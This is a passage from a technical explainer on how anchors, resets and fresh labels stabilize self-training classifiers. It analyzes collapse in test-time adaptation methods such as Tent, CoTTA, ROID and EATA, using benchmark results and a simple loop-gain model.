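# Anchors, resets and fresh ground truth as stabilizers of self-updating learners

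## How a learner that trains on its own output goes wrong

A self-updating learner is a machine-learning model that keeps training after its initial training, at least partly on labels, data or rewards that it produced or influenced. An image classifier in a vehicle may adjust to fog by learning from its own guesses about foggy pictures. A language model may train on text that earlier language models wrote. An insurer's fraud model selects the claims that investigators examine, and their findings become its next training labels. With this kind of learning, nobody has to provide correct answers for every case, and the model can follow changes that its builders did not foresee. However, the model's errors also enter its training data, and the next version learns them.

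Engineers usually add something to stabilize the loop, such as an anchor, a reset or fresh ground truth. An anchor is a fixed or slowly moving reference (weights, output probabilities or data) that training pulls the learner back toward. A reset returns some or all of the weights to earlier values in one step. Fresh ground truth is new information about correct answers that does not depend on the learner's output, such as labels from a human annotator. They act on different parts of the loop, and their differences are easiest to see in a learner that has none of them.

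### Self-training and Tent

In self-training, a model predicts labels for new inputs and then learns from those predictions, called pseudo-labels, as if they were correct. Test-time adaptation applies this idea to a deployed classifier, which keeps adjusting to the unlabeled images it receives. The source model is the classifier before any of these adjustments.

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, gave the field its standard method. The name is short for "test entropy", and the quantity that Tent minimizes is the entropy of the classifier's prediction,

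H = −Σ p(c) log p(c),

where p(c) is the probability that the classifier gives to class c and the sum runs over all classes. A picture that gets 60% "cat" and 40% "dog" has an entropy of 0.67 (with natural logarithms). At 90% and 10% the entropy falls to 0.33, and at 100% it is zero. Minimizing H therefore means raising whichever class already leads.

For each batch of pictures, Tent first recomputes the averages and variances that the network's normalization layers use to rescale their inputs. The network then makes its predictions, and Tent takes one gradient step to lower their entropy. The step changes only the normalization layers' scale and shift settings, which are less than 1% of the network's parameters, and affects predictions from the next batch onward. Tent uses no correct labels. *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2022) describes entropy minimization as self-training in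 which each prediction serves directly as its own pseudo-label.

The case for training a model on its own predictions rests on Wang and colleagues' observation that confident predictions tend to be right more often. The approach works at first. ImageNet-C is a set of photographs from 1,000 classes with 15 types of artificial corruption, such as noise, blur and snow, at five levels of severity. Tent reduced the error on it to 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for a network that only recomputed its normalization statistics.

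In side experiments, updating all of the network's weights instead of the small subset never beat the source model. On the large shift from handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%. Wang and colleagues also noted that the objective has a trivial solution for any single picture, because the model can put all probability on the leading class. They expected to avoid this by optimizing shared parameters over whole batches. Sharing parameters is not enough, according to *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (Han, Na and Hwang, 2025), which reports that entropy minimization often ends with the model predicting the same class for every image.

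### What happens over a long run

The ImageNet-C tests reset Tent to its source weights before each corruption, which hides any damage that builds up. *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* ran Tent through 15 corruptions of CIFAR100-C, a 100-class benchmark, without resetting it. On the first corruption Tent's error was 37.2%, about half the source model's 73.0%. By the third, Tent was slightly worse than the source model (41.7% against 39.4%), and on the last its error was 90.4%. The source model's error on that last corruption was 41.2%, so the images were not especially hard and the damage was in Tent's adapted weights. Other test-time adaptation methods can do much better. Tent's mean error over the whole sequence was 60.9%, while *Distilling Image Prototypes for Guided Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports 27.8% for a newer method on the same benchmark.

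A sequence of fifteen corruptions is short compared with the time a deployed system spends in use, so Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) built a much longer test in *RDumb*, called Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC). Every image has two corruptions, each with a severity between 0 and 5. During a run, one severity falls and the other rises in steps of 0.25, so that zoom blur, for example, gradually gives way to snow. One run contains 7.5 million images, ten times as many as the longest comparable earlier benchmark.

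The design also controls difficulty. Press and colleagues measured the accuracy of a standard source model, a ResNet-50 network, on each pair of corruptions at each combination of severities, using more than 463 million corrupted images. They then chose paths along which the source model's accuracy stays nearly constant, at about 34% for CCC-Easy, 17% for CCC-Medium and 2% for CCC-Hard. Each level has nine runs, which combine three speeds of change with three orderings of the corruptions. Because the images do not get harder along a path, a lasting fall in accuracy must come from the adaptation.

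On CCC-Easy, Tent averaged 3.9% accuracy, while the source model scored 34.1% without adaptation. The corresponding figures were 1.4% and 17.3% on CCC-Medium, and 0.51% and 1.5% on CCC-Hard. A network that recomputed its normalization statistics for every batch, as Tent does, but took no gradient steps reached 42.6% on CCC-Easy. So adjusting the statistics to the new images improved accuracy, but training on the network's own predictions erased that gain and most of the source model's original accuracy.

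Press and colleagues count a model as collapsed when its accuracy falls below that of the unadapted source model. By that standard, all but one of the previously published methods they tested collapsed in at least some setting. The length of the test matters. ETA, a descendant of Tent that skips uncertain and repetitive images, showed no sign of collapse over the 750,000 images of the earlier benchmark, but its accuracy fell to 1.1% on CCC-Medium. Periodic resets prevented this collapse. A later reset-based method, presented in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026), reached 51.4% on CCC-Easy.

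Self-training classifiers do not always collapse. Press and colleagues ran Tent through 100 million images from CIFAR10-C, which has only ten classes, at the highest severity and saw no collapse. This result depends partly on the comparison with the source model, which is weak at that severity and therefore easy to beat. *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* used a gentler version in which severity rises and falls, and Tent's error was 30.7%, compared with 24.8% for the source model.

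### Why the mistakes feed themselves

Tent can improve accuracy at first even when all of its initial pseudo-labels are wrong. In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) removed from the adaptation data every image that the source model already classified correctly, 45% of the total, so that every initial pseudo-label on the remaining images was wrong. Accuracy on separate held-out images still rose by 10.5 percentage points, compared with 12.4 when nothing was removed.

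One proposed explanation concerns the network's embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent images internally. Entropy minimization draws embeddings into tighter clusters. At first, these clusters stay close to the embeddings of the original training images of each class, and accuracy rises. With further steps, they drift away and accuracy falls. The clusters became tighter in more than 98% of cases whether accuracy was rising or falling, so tightness alone doesn't show whether the network is improving.

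*RDumb* shows the same path in an artificial two-dimensional example. The data are two clouds of points, one per class, with extra noise mostly at right angles to the direction that separates them. Entropy minimization finds the separating direction and stays there when the noise is moderate, but when the noise is much stronger, it passes through that direction, because nothing in the objective marks where to stop, and continues toward one in which predictions are confident and wrong.

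Hoang, Vo and Do (2023), in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, analyzed how accumulating errors affect a simpler learner. It stores an average for each of two clusters, assigns each new point to a cluster, and moves each stored average toward the points just assigned to it. Suppose that 20% of the points assigned to cluster 0 really belong to cluster 1. The average of the assigned points then lies a fifth of the way toward cluster 1, and the stored average moves there and stops, so a constant error rate produces a constant bias. The learner collapses, with every point assigned to cluster 0, only if the error rate keeps rising. Hoang and colleagues impose that rise in their simulation, so their theorem describes the effects of a rising error rate but doesn't explain why it would rise.

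In *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) offer a plausible explanation of how collapse begins. In ordinary use, they argue, a change in the images pushes some classes across the classifier's decision boundary before adaptation begins. Tent then tightens the group on each side, including the misplaced images, without moving the boundary. Nearby images receive similar gradients, so borderline images follow the group, and the next update starts from more lopsided predictions.

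The clearest example is ImageNet-C under heavy fog. Geysers make up 0.2% of the images, but the source model labeled 25.5% of all images "geyser", perhaps because fog resembles steam. After entropy minimization, the share rose to 99.3%. Similarly, about half the tissue images from a new hospital showed tumors, but the source model labeled 85% "normal" and the adapted model labeled all of them "normal". On images from a different hospital, however, adaptation lowered the share labeled "normal" from 62.8% to 52.4%, close to the true 49.8%. The same update reduced a modest bias but magnified severe ones, which suggests a threshold between them, though these cases don't show where it lies.

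Hoang and colleagues define collapse by its end state, in which classes that still occur in the data disappear from the predictions. They think a model cannot recover from it without a reset. Collapse can also be sudden. Lim and colleagues tracked ten classes during a run of ETA on CCC-Hard and saw varied predictions narrow abruptly, until the model assigned no image to any of the ten. An operator without labels cannot be sure that such a change is collapse, because the incoming images may really have become less varied.

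### A model of the loop in one equation

A threshold between errors that shrink and errors that grow is the central feature of a model by Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*. Its setting is a platform that predicts how long people will watch a video, shows the videos with high predictions more prominently, and later retrains on the watch times that result. Write f(t) for the prediction in round t. Hardt assumes that the average outcome for a given video is αf* + βf(t). The platform then fits a new prediction by least squares, with a penalty of δ times the square of the prediction. Setting the derivative to zero gives

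f(t+1) = (αf* + βf(t)) / (1+δ).

Here f* is the part of the outcome that does not depend on the model, such as the quality of the video, and it serves as the truth below. The number α measures how strongly f* affects the training data, and the feedback β measures how strongly the model's current prediction does. The engineer chooses the penalty δ, which holds predictions down.

Each round multiplies the prediction's deviation from its resting point by β/(1+δ), the loop gain. Deviations grow if the loop gain is above 1 in absolute value; if it is below 1, they die out and the learner settles at αf*/(1+δ−β). Hardt's main point is that a large enough δ stabilizes feedback of any strength, and that even a weak independent signal then determines the direction in which retraining settles. The size of the prediction is still wrong, but this does little harm if the platform only ranks videos.

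Tent does not minimize squared error, and its feedback changes from step to step, so the equation is at most a rough description of the classifier. For Tent, α is close to zero because it receives no outside labels. α may not be exactly zero, since the results in *The Entropy Enigma* suggest that the natural grouping of the pictures carries some information about their classes.

Hardt's penalty pulls the prediction toward zero. The anchors in actual use mostly pull toward the source model, whose prediction can be written f0. Replacing the penalty δf² with δ(f−f0)² changes the recursion to

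f(t+1) = (αf* + βf(t) + δf0) / (1+δ),

and setting f(t+1) equal to f(t) gives the fixed point

(αf* + δf0) / (1+δ−β).

This variant and the figures that follow are original algebra on Hardt's model, not Hardt's own results. The loop gain is still β/(1+δ). Let the truth be f* = 1 and the learner start as the source model, at f0 = 0.4.

| α | β | δ | Loop gain | Course of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
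| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | Settles at 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Settles faster, at 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 0 | 1.05 | Diverges |
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 0.5 | 0.7 | Settles at 0.67 |
| 0 | 1.05 | 0, with a reset every 10 steps | 1.05 between resets | Climbs from 0.4 to about 0.65, again and again |

#### Lowering the loop gain

With β = 0.9, the loop is stable without an anchor. It converges slowly to the correct value, reaching 0.79 after ten rounds and 0.93 after twenty. With the anchor, the learner comes within 0.01 of its resting point in five rounds, but that resting point is half the correct value. Adding the anchor here would make the learner settle faster but lose most of the possible improvement.

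When β = 1.05 and there is no penalty, the prediction passes the truth during the fifth round and reaches about 25 by the fiftieth. The learner improves for the first few rounds, so it would look successful to anyone who stopped watching then. The independent signal is as strong as before (α = 0.1), but it cannot stabilize a loop whose gain exceeds 1. With the anchor, the learner settles at 0.67, which is a third below the truth but still better than the source model.

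The strength of the pull toward the source model, δ, affects where the learner settles, and even a stable loop can settle far from the true value of 1. At δ = 5 the learner barely leaves the source model and settles at 0.42. At δ = 0.06 the loop is only just stable and settles at 12.4. The best value, δ = 0.25, brings the learner exactly to 1, but finding that value requires knowing the truth, which the learner doesn't.

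The result also depends on how good the source model used as the anchor is. If the source model had started at 0.1, the stable loop in the second row would settle at 0.25 instead of 0.5. This is a practical concern on CCC-Hard, where the source model is correct about 1.5% of the time. *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) tests this by damaging the source model's weights with random noise before anchoring to it.

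#### Erasing accumulated error

A reset does not change the loop gain. In the last row of the table, the prediction still grows by 5% a round, rising from 0.4 to 0.65 over ten rounds before the reset returns it to 0.4. With twenty rounds between resets it would reach 1.06, so the interval determines how large the worst error gets.

In this example the prediction climbs toward the truth only by coincidence. With α = 0, f* drops out of the equation, so the learner would follow the same path if the correct answer were 0 or −1. Replacing the resets with an anchor would not fix this, since with δ = 0.5 the learner would settle at 0.44 whatever the truth was. Resets also discard good learning along with bad. Resets every ten rounds would keep the slow, stable learner in the first row from ever passing 0.79.

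#### Bringing in outside information

Only the term αf* contains information about the correct answer. A learner that copies itself perfectly, with α = 0 and β = 1, stays at 0.4 forever. If correct labels replace a tenth of its pseudo-labels, the average label becomes 0.1f* + 0.9f(t), which is the first row of the table, and the learner approaches 1. Each correct label adds some information about the right answer and also replaces a pseudo-label that would have fed the learner's own output back into training. Hardt finds a similar effect for language models that train partly on generated text.

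A small share of correct labels is not always so effective. If the learner's own labels exaggerate by 5%, so that β = 1.05, making a tenth of the labels correct lowers the loop gain to 0.945. That is enough to stop the divergence, but the prediction settles at 1.82. Getting closer to the true value of 1 would take a larger share of correct labels or some other way to limit the remaining feedback.

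## Restoring random weights to their original values: CoTTA

*Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, which showed how Tent deteriorates over fifteen corruptions, also proposed a remedy called CoTTA. A CoTTA classifier still learns from its own predictions, but it produces its pseudo-labels more carefully. At every step, it also resets a small random selection of its weights to their values in the source model. The paper argues that these resets let CoTTA safely train all of the network's weights, not just a small subset as Tent does.

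### One step of CoTTA

CoTTA uses three copies of the network. The source model never changes. The student learns from each new batch of images, and the teacher, whose weights follow the student's slowly, supplies the labels. All three start out identical. When a batch arrives, CoTTA does the following:

1. The teacher predicts a label for each image. If the source model is confident about the image, this prediction becomes the pseudo-label. If not, CoTTA makes random variants of the image (32 in the CIFAR experiments), for example by blurring or flipping it, and averages the teacher's predictions for them.
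2. The student takes one gradient step toward the pseudo-labels. It minimizes −Σ t(c) log s(c), where t(c) and s(c) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to class c.
3. The teacher's weights move a small fraction of the way toward the student's.
4. Each student weight returns to its source value with probability p, and otherwise keeps its current value.

The teacher's predictions also serve as the output of the whole system.

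The teacher and the restoration deal with different errors. Since the teacher averages the student's weights over many steps, one misleading batch barely changes the pseudo-labels. But if the student keeps moving in the same wrong direction, the teacher eventually follows, and its labels then reinforce the error. Restoration adds a fixed reference, the original weights. It doesn't improve the label of any particular image, and it is as likely to remove useful changes as harmful ones.

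### How long an update lasts

A change to a student weight survives one step with probability 1 − p, and k steps with probability (1 − p)^k. The half-life of an update is therefore ln 0.5 / ln(1 − p) steps. The table compares two values of p for a run on the long CCC benchmark, assuming 7.5 million images and 64 images per step.

| | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Half-life | 69 steps | 693 steps |
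| Images processed in one half-life | about 4,400 | about 44,000 |
| Share of an update left after 1,000 steps | 0.004% | 37% |
| Times each weight is restored in a CCC run | about 1,170 | about 117 |

An error can last longer than these figures because, by the time a weight returns to its source value, the teacher has absorbed part of the change and other weights have adjusted to it. The teacher's next labels may then push the weight back to its value before the reset.

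*Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* uses p = 0.01 in all its experiments, on CIFAR10-C, CIFAR100-C, ImageNet-C and a set of driving scenes. Press and colleagues, who ran CoTTA on CCC, describe it as restoring 0.1% of the weights at each step (p = 0.001), and do not explain the difference. If they used that value, their version of CoTTA kept its updates ten times as long as the original, and restoring more weights at each step might have given better results.

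### Good results in the original tests

*Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* added the parts of CoTTA one at a time on CIFAR10-C, with fifteen corruptions in a row at the highest severity. Tent's error without resets was 20.7%. Adding the slowly moving teacher lowered it to 18.3%, averaging over altered images then lowered it to 17.4%, and restoration to 16.2%. The first improvement is hard to attribute to the teacher alone, because CoTTA also trains many more weights than Tent.

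Restoration helped mainly late in the sequence, as one would expect if it removes accumulated damage. It made almost no difference on the first corruption and slightly raised the error on the next two, from 21.0% to 21.3% and from 26.0% to 26.6%. It lowered the error on the twelfth, reduced contrast, from 13.6% to 10.6%. A version of Tent that was reset using information about when each corruption began had an error of 12.1% on that corruption.

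In the paper's longest-running experiment, a network trained on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs, had to assign a class such as "road" or "pedestrian" to every pixel in driving scenes photographed in fog, at night, in rain and in snow. It adapted to 400 unlabeled pictures of each condition and went through the four conditions ten times. The score was mean intersection over union, which measures how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones. CoTTA averaged 58.6%, compared with 56.7% for the unadapted model and 52.3% for Tent. Tent's score in fog fell from 69.0% in the first round to 61.8% in the last, while CoTTA's went from 70.9% to 70.8%.

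CoTTA was therefore stable, but it gained almost nothing from seeing the same conditions again. The half-life of the student's weight changes may explain this. The network processed one picture per step, so 1,200 steps passed between one foggy stage and the next. At p = 0.01, fewer than one in 100,000 of the student's weight changes from the earlier fog would last that long. The teacher retains changes for longer, but it keeps averaging in the weights of a student that has lost them.

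### Collapse on a longer test

On CCC, Press and colleagues found that CoTTA did worse than no adaptation at all three levels of difficulty.

| Accuracy | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted model | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| CoTTA | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |

CoTTA had outperformed the unadapted model on a shorter test, averaging 34.0% accuracy against 18.0% on 750,000 ImageNet-C images with the corruptions presented one after another. CoTTA's accuracy was already declining, but the test ended before it fell below the unadapted model's, and the average included the good early period. The corruptions in ImageNet-C also differ greatly in difficulty, which makes a gradual decline hard to distinguish from a series of harder images. CCC is longer and keeps the difficulty steady, so the decline is much easier to see.

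Marsden, Döbler and Yang (2023), in *Universal Test-time Adaptation through Weight Ensembling, Diversity Weighting, and Prior Correction*, observed the same effect of test length across a range of methods. Every method they compared lowered the error with 5,000 images per corruption, but very few avoided collapsing or getting worse again with 50,000.

Whether CoTTA helps depends on the type of network as well as the length of the sequence. Marsden and colleagues tested it with a ResNet-50, the network used on CCC, and with a vision transformer. With the ResNet-50, CoTTA lowered the error on both a sequence of ImageNet-C corruptions and a collection of sketches, where the type of image never changed. With the vision transformer, the error was higher than without adaptation in both tests, rising from 60.2% to 77.0% on the corruptions and from 70.6% to 95.5% on the sketches.

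CoTTA kept improving in one long test, in which Lim and colleagues repeated a cycle of four severe corruptions twenty times. Its accuracy rose from 18.8% in the first cycle to 37.2% in the last, while the source model scored 3.1%. Perhaps the slow teacher needed several cycles to catch up with the student, and the return of the same four corruptions kept renewing what the student had learned. Their results on CCC resembled the earlier ones. CoTTA reached 17.5% on CCC-Easy and 9.8% on CCC-Medium, about half the source model's accuracy or a little more. On CCC-Hard it scored 1.5%, slightly above the source model's 1.3%.

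### Why limiting drift does not correct the labels

Restoration limits how far the weights can move. If every step pushes a weight by d in the same direction, its average distance from the source value levels off at roughly d/p, or 100 steps' worth of movement at p = 0.01. But a network can stay within such a limit and still predict badly. When Press and colleagues ran ETA on CCC-Medium without resets, its weights grew noticeably only well after its accuracy had collapsed. They concluded that penalizing large weights is not enough to prevent collapse. This supports the same conclusion about CoTTA only indirectly, because they tested a different method and measured the size of the weights, not their distance from the source values.

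The loop gain gives a rough estimate of how strong the restoration must be. Suppose self-training multiplies an error by β at each step, and restoration then removes a fraction p of it. The loop gain is then β(1 − p). At p = 0.01 this is below 1 only if β is less than about 1.0101, and at p = 0.001 only if β is less than about 1.001. An error that grows by 5% a step requires p to be at least 0.048, which cuts the half-life of every update, good or bad, to about 14 steps. Real networks do not respond to their weights this simply, but stronger restoration still makes them more stable and erases what they have learned faster.

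Restoration adds no information about the correct labels, even when it is strong enough to stop the growth. In the fog example, the source model already labeled far too many pictures "geyser", so restoring the student's weights could undo only what self-training had added to that mistake.

### Text classifiers

CoTTA has also done poorly on text. In *CTTA-T*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2025) took a language model trained to classify English film reviews as positive or negative and adapted it to a sequence of seven datasets in several languages. CoTTA was less accurate than the unadapted model on all seven. The difference was only 0.01 percentage points on the first dataset, which also consisted of English film reviews, but 9.5 points on Japanese text.

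In question answering, CoTTA's accuracy depended heavily on the sequence of tasks. On one sequence of seven tasks, it gave exactly the right answer 53.8% of the time, slightly more often than the unadapted model (52.5%). On one sequence of eleven tasks, it scored 16.0%, while the unadapted model scored 55.9%. Liu and colleagues had to replace the image alterations with random word deletions and substitutions, which may have made the pseudo-labels worse. CoTTA took about 0.2 seconds per example, roughly six times as long as the unadapted model.

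Liu and colleagues argue that CoTTA's restoration overwrites sensitive weights in the student. Their method restores random weights in the teacher instead. It also filters out unreliable labels and varies how quickly the teacher's weights follow the student's. Averaged over six task sequences, the adapted model answered 55.9% of questions exactly right, compared with 54.2% for the unadapted model. Without restoration, the score fell to 47.6%, a far larger drop than removing either of the other two components caused.

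Random restoration can therefore be valuable in text models too. The experiment is weaker evidence about which network should receive it, because Liu and colleagues removed restoration instead of moving it to the student. They argue that the student should not be restored because its weights produce the final predictions. That is true of their method, but in the original CoTTA the teacher makes the predictions, so restoring the student affects them only indirectly.

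### Averaging with the source weights

ROID, the method that Marsden and colleagues propose, replaces the random mask with a weighted average. After each update, every trained weight moves 1% of the way back to its source value:

new weight = 0.99 × current weight + 0.01 × source weight.

After k steps, 0.99^k of an update remains, so the half-life is again 69 steps. On average, this pulls the weights back as strongly as CoTTA's restoration at p = 0.01. At each step, CoTTA fully restores a random 1% of the weights on average, while ROID moves every weight 1% of the way back to its original value, which avoids sudden changes to individual weights.

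ROID also differs from CoTTA in that it trains only the normalization layers and gives more influence to images whose predictions are confident and differ from the classes it has recently been predicting. Marsden and colleagues measured the effects of this weighting and of the averaging separately by adding first one and then the other to a basic self-training method. The figures below are the average errors at each stage.

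| Order of the images | Unadapted | Self-training | With weighted images | With averaging too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One type of shift after another | 61.7% | 52.6% | 46.1% | 45.0% |
| All types of shift mixed together | 57.7% | 66.7% | 46.4% | 46.9% |
| One after another, sorted by class | 54.6% | 80.0% | 60.4% | 46.7% |

When the classes arrived in random order, most of the improvement came from choosing which images to learn from. Averaging with the source weights added little, and it slightly raised the error when the types of shift were mixed. Averaging helped much more when the images arrived sorted by class, so that the model might see a long run of one class before any other. In that setting, weighting the images still left the model worse than no adaptation, and averaging made it better.

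ROID has been much more accurate than CoTTA on CCC. In tests by Lim and colleagues with a ResNet-50, its accuracy was 49.9% on CCC-Easy, 40.5% on CCC-Medium and 12.5% on CCC-Hard. ROID's average pull toward the source model is no stronger than that of CoTTA as originally published, so much of its advantage probably comes from weighting images and training fewer weights.

A related method, CMF (continual momentum filtering), also updates the reference, by blending the current model into the stored source model. Lim and colleagues found that CMF nearly matched ROID on the two easier levels, with accuracies of 49.3% and 40.6%, but fell to 0.9% on CCC-Hard. This fits the concern that a reference updated from the learner can absorb its errors, though the comparison does not isolate the effect of updating the reference. ROID's result also suggests that a fixed source model can be a useful anchor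 even where it classifies only 1.3% of the images correctly.

A fixed reference didn't always protect ROID, however. With a vision transformer on CCC-Hard, it averaged 14.3% accuracy, slightly below the unadapted model's 14.8%. The standard deviation across the nine runs was 8.2 percentage points, so ROID may have collapsed in some runs and adapted well in others.

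## Penalizing changes to important weights: EATA

CoTTA restores randomly chosen weights, and ROID pulls every trained weight back at the same rate, so neither gives extra protection to the weights that matter most to the predictions. EATA (efficient anti-forgetting test-time adaptation) adds a penalty that grows as a weight moves away from its source value, and grows faster for the weights that matter most to the source model. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) had proposed such a penalty in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* for networks that learn several tasks one after another.

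### Elastic weight consolidation

A network that has learned task A and then trains only on task B usually gets much worse at A, because the new training overwrites weights that A needs. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) reduces this damage by adding a penalty to the loss for task B:

loss = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ_i*)².

Here θ_i is the current value of weight i, θ_i* is its value after task A, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. F_i is the weight's Fisher information, which measures how strongly small changes to the weight alter the network's output probabilities. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that ties each weight to its old value and is stiffer for more important weights.

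The formula comes from Bayes' rule. If the data for the two tasks are independent, then

log p(θ | A, B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) − log p(B).

The first term on the right is the loss on task B with its sign reversed, and the last does not depend on the weights. Everything the network learned from task A is therefore in p(θ | A), the probability distribution over weights after task A. Nobody can compute that distribution exactly for a large network, so EWC approximates it with a Gaussian centered on θ*, with precision (one divided by the variance) F_i for each weight. The logarithm of this Gaussian is −½ Σ F_i (θ_i − θ_i*)² plus a constant, which gives the penalty with λ = 1, though in practice λ is adjustable. The approximation ignores interactions between weights, since it uses only the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix.

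Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on images of handwritten digits, creating each new task by shuffling the pixels in a different fixed order. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. Penalizing changes to every weight equally preserved the first task much better but left the network too little freedom to learn the second. With EWC, it learned the second task without forgetting the first. All of these tasks came with correct labels, so the network was not training on its own wrong predictions.

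### What EATA changes

Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, adapted the penalty for a classifier that receives no labels. For each image x, EATA minimizes

S(x) H(x) + λ Σ ω_i (θ_i − θ_i⁰)²,

where H is the prediction entropy that Tent minimizes, θ_i⁰ is the weight's value in the source model, and ω_i is its importance. The factor S(x) decides how much the image counts. It is zero if the entropy is more than 40% of its maximum, or if the prediction is too similar to the average of earlier ones. Among the remaining images, those with more confident predictions count more. Without the penalty, the method is called ETA.

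EATA estimates each weight's importance once, before adaptation starts. It takes a small set of unlabeled images of the kind the source model was trained on and uses the source model's predictions as pseudo-labels. A weight's importance is the squared gradient of the loss with respect to that weight, averaged over the images. Niu and colleagues used 2,000 images but found that 300 were enough for stable results.

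Like Tent, EATA trains only the scale and shift settings of the normalization layers. In a ResNet-50, these are about 53,000 of the 25.5 million parameters, so the penalty needs little extra memory.

The Bayesian argument for EWC does not carry over to EATA. In EWC, the loss on task B represents evidence from correctly labeled data, but EATA replaces it with a measure of the model's confidence in its own predictions. The importance scores also describe the original kind of image. A weight that hardly affects predictions on clear photographs gets a weak penalty, even if it strongly affects predictions in fog. EATA's penalty therefore protects what the source model could already do and helps only indirectly on the new images.

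### How far a weight can drift

Suppose self-training pushes a weight with a steady gradient of size g. At a distance d from the source value, the penalty pushes back with a gradient of 2λωd. The weight comes to rest where the two are equal:

d = g / (2λω).

The table applies this to two weights with g = 0.01. The gradient and importance scores are invented for illustration, while the penalty strength (λ = 2,000), learning rate and momentum come from Niu and colleagues' ImageNet experiments.

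| | Important weight | Unimportant weight |
|---|---|---|
| Importance ω | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| Distance from source at rest | 0.0025 | 0.25 |
| Steps to cover half that distance | about 70 | about 6,900 |
| Images processed in that time | about 4,400 | about 440,000 |

The unimportant weight drifts a hundred times as far as the important one. Doubling λ would halve both distances. Without the penalty, as in ETA, each weight would keep moving and end up about 2.9 from its source value after the 7.5 million images of a CCC run.

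The important weight returns toward its source value about as quickly as all weights do in ROID. The unimportant weight moves so slowly that it would still be moving at the end of a 750,000-image test. Short tests can therefore miss some of the drift that the penalty allows.

Assuming a steady gradient is optimistic, because moving a weight changes the predictions and hence the next gradient. If the gradient grows with distance d, as g + kd, the resting point becomes g/(2λω − k), which exists only if 2λω is greater than k. In the example, 2λω is 4 for the important weight and 0.04 for the unimportant one. Feedback of k = 0.1 would barely affect the first weight, but the second would never settle. A penalty can be strong enough for most weights and still leave some with a loop gain above 1.

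### The benefit and cost of the penalty

In Niu and colleagues' main test, which reset the model before each of the fifteen ImageNet-C corruptions, the penalty made little difference. The average error was 51.9% for ETA, 52.2% for EATA and 57.4% for Tent. Most of the improvement over Tent therefore came from choosing which images to learn from.

The penalty was meant to preserve accuracy on uncorrupted images. Niu and colleagues adapted the model to one corruption after another without resets, testing it on the original ImageNet photographs after each one. Tent's accuracy on these photographs fell rapidly after the first three corruptions, eventually to 0%. EATA's stayed "very close" to its level before any adaptation to corrupted images, a result the paper presents as a graph. The models could readapt to the clean photographs during these tests, so the result shows that EATA could still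 do well on them, but not whether its weights were equally good before readapting.

Press and colleagues compared ETA and EATA over longer runs.

| Accuracy | Unadapted | ETA | EATA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C corruptions in sequence (750,000 images) | 18.0% | 43.8% | 41.8% |
| CCC-Easy | 34.1% | 41.4% | 48.2% |
| CCC-Medium | 17.3% | 1.1% | 35.4% |
| CCC-Hard | 1.5% | 0.23% | 8.7% |

Adding the penalty lowered accuracy by two percentage points on the short benchmark, but on CCC-Medium the model collapsed without it and reached twice the source model's accuracy with it. Press and colleagues attribute the loss on the short benchmark to slower adaptation, because the model has to satisfy two objectives at once.

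That loss of accuracy depends on the penalty's strength. Press and colleagues also tried a weaker penalty, λ = 100, which worked best on a separate set of corruptions. Accuracy on the short benchmark rose to 46.7%, higher than ETA's, so a weaker penalty could improve even a short run. Accuracy also rose slightly on CCC-Medium, to 36.5%, but fell from 8.7% to 3.8% on CCC-Hard. The best strength therefore depends on the images, and an operator without labels has no direct way to find it.

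EATA also relies on filtering out uncertain images. When Press and colleagues raised the entropy limit from 40% to 70% of the maximum, EATA trained on many more uncertain predictions, and its accuracy fell almost to chance on all three levels of CCC despite the penalty.

Minimizing entropy makes a model more confident whether or not it is right, even with good filtering. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by the EATA team, keeps the penalty and the selection of images but changes the main objective. It trains the network to agree with randomly chosen parts of itself, and lowers the network's confidence on images where the full network and the part predict different labels.

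### Failures with vision transformers

EATA did worse with a vision transformer. It still beat the unadapted model on the short benchmark, with 44.4% accuracy against 40.1%, but it fell behind on CCC-Medium (38.5% against 42.0%) and much further behind on CCC-Hard (8.6% against 22.0%). Two other transformer-based networks gained a little from EATA on CCC-Medium, but they also fell below their unadapted accuracy on CCC-Hard.

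Press and colleagues tried to prevent the collapse by strengthening the penalty. Accuracy on CCC-Medium fell instead, from 38.5% at λ = 2,000 to 27.8% at 3,000 and 16.5% at 4,000. This is surprising because a stronger penalty should keep the weights closer to the source model's, and the source model scored 42.0%.

One possible explanation is that the penalty was too strong for the size of the training steps. Without momentum, at λ = 2,000 and EATA's usual learning rate, the penalty alone would multiply a weight's displacement from its source value by 1 − ω at each step. A weight with ω above 2 would overshoot its source value and land farther away on the other side, and the swings would keep growing. At λ = 4,000, this would happen to any weight with ω above 1. Momentum raises these limits but does not remove them. This explanation is a conjecture, because Press and colleagues report accuracy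 but not how individual weights moved. Repeating the experiment with smaller steps would test it.

### Why two studies disagree about CCC-Hard

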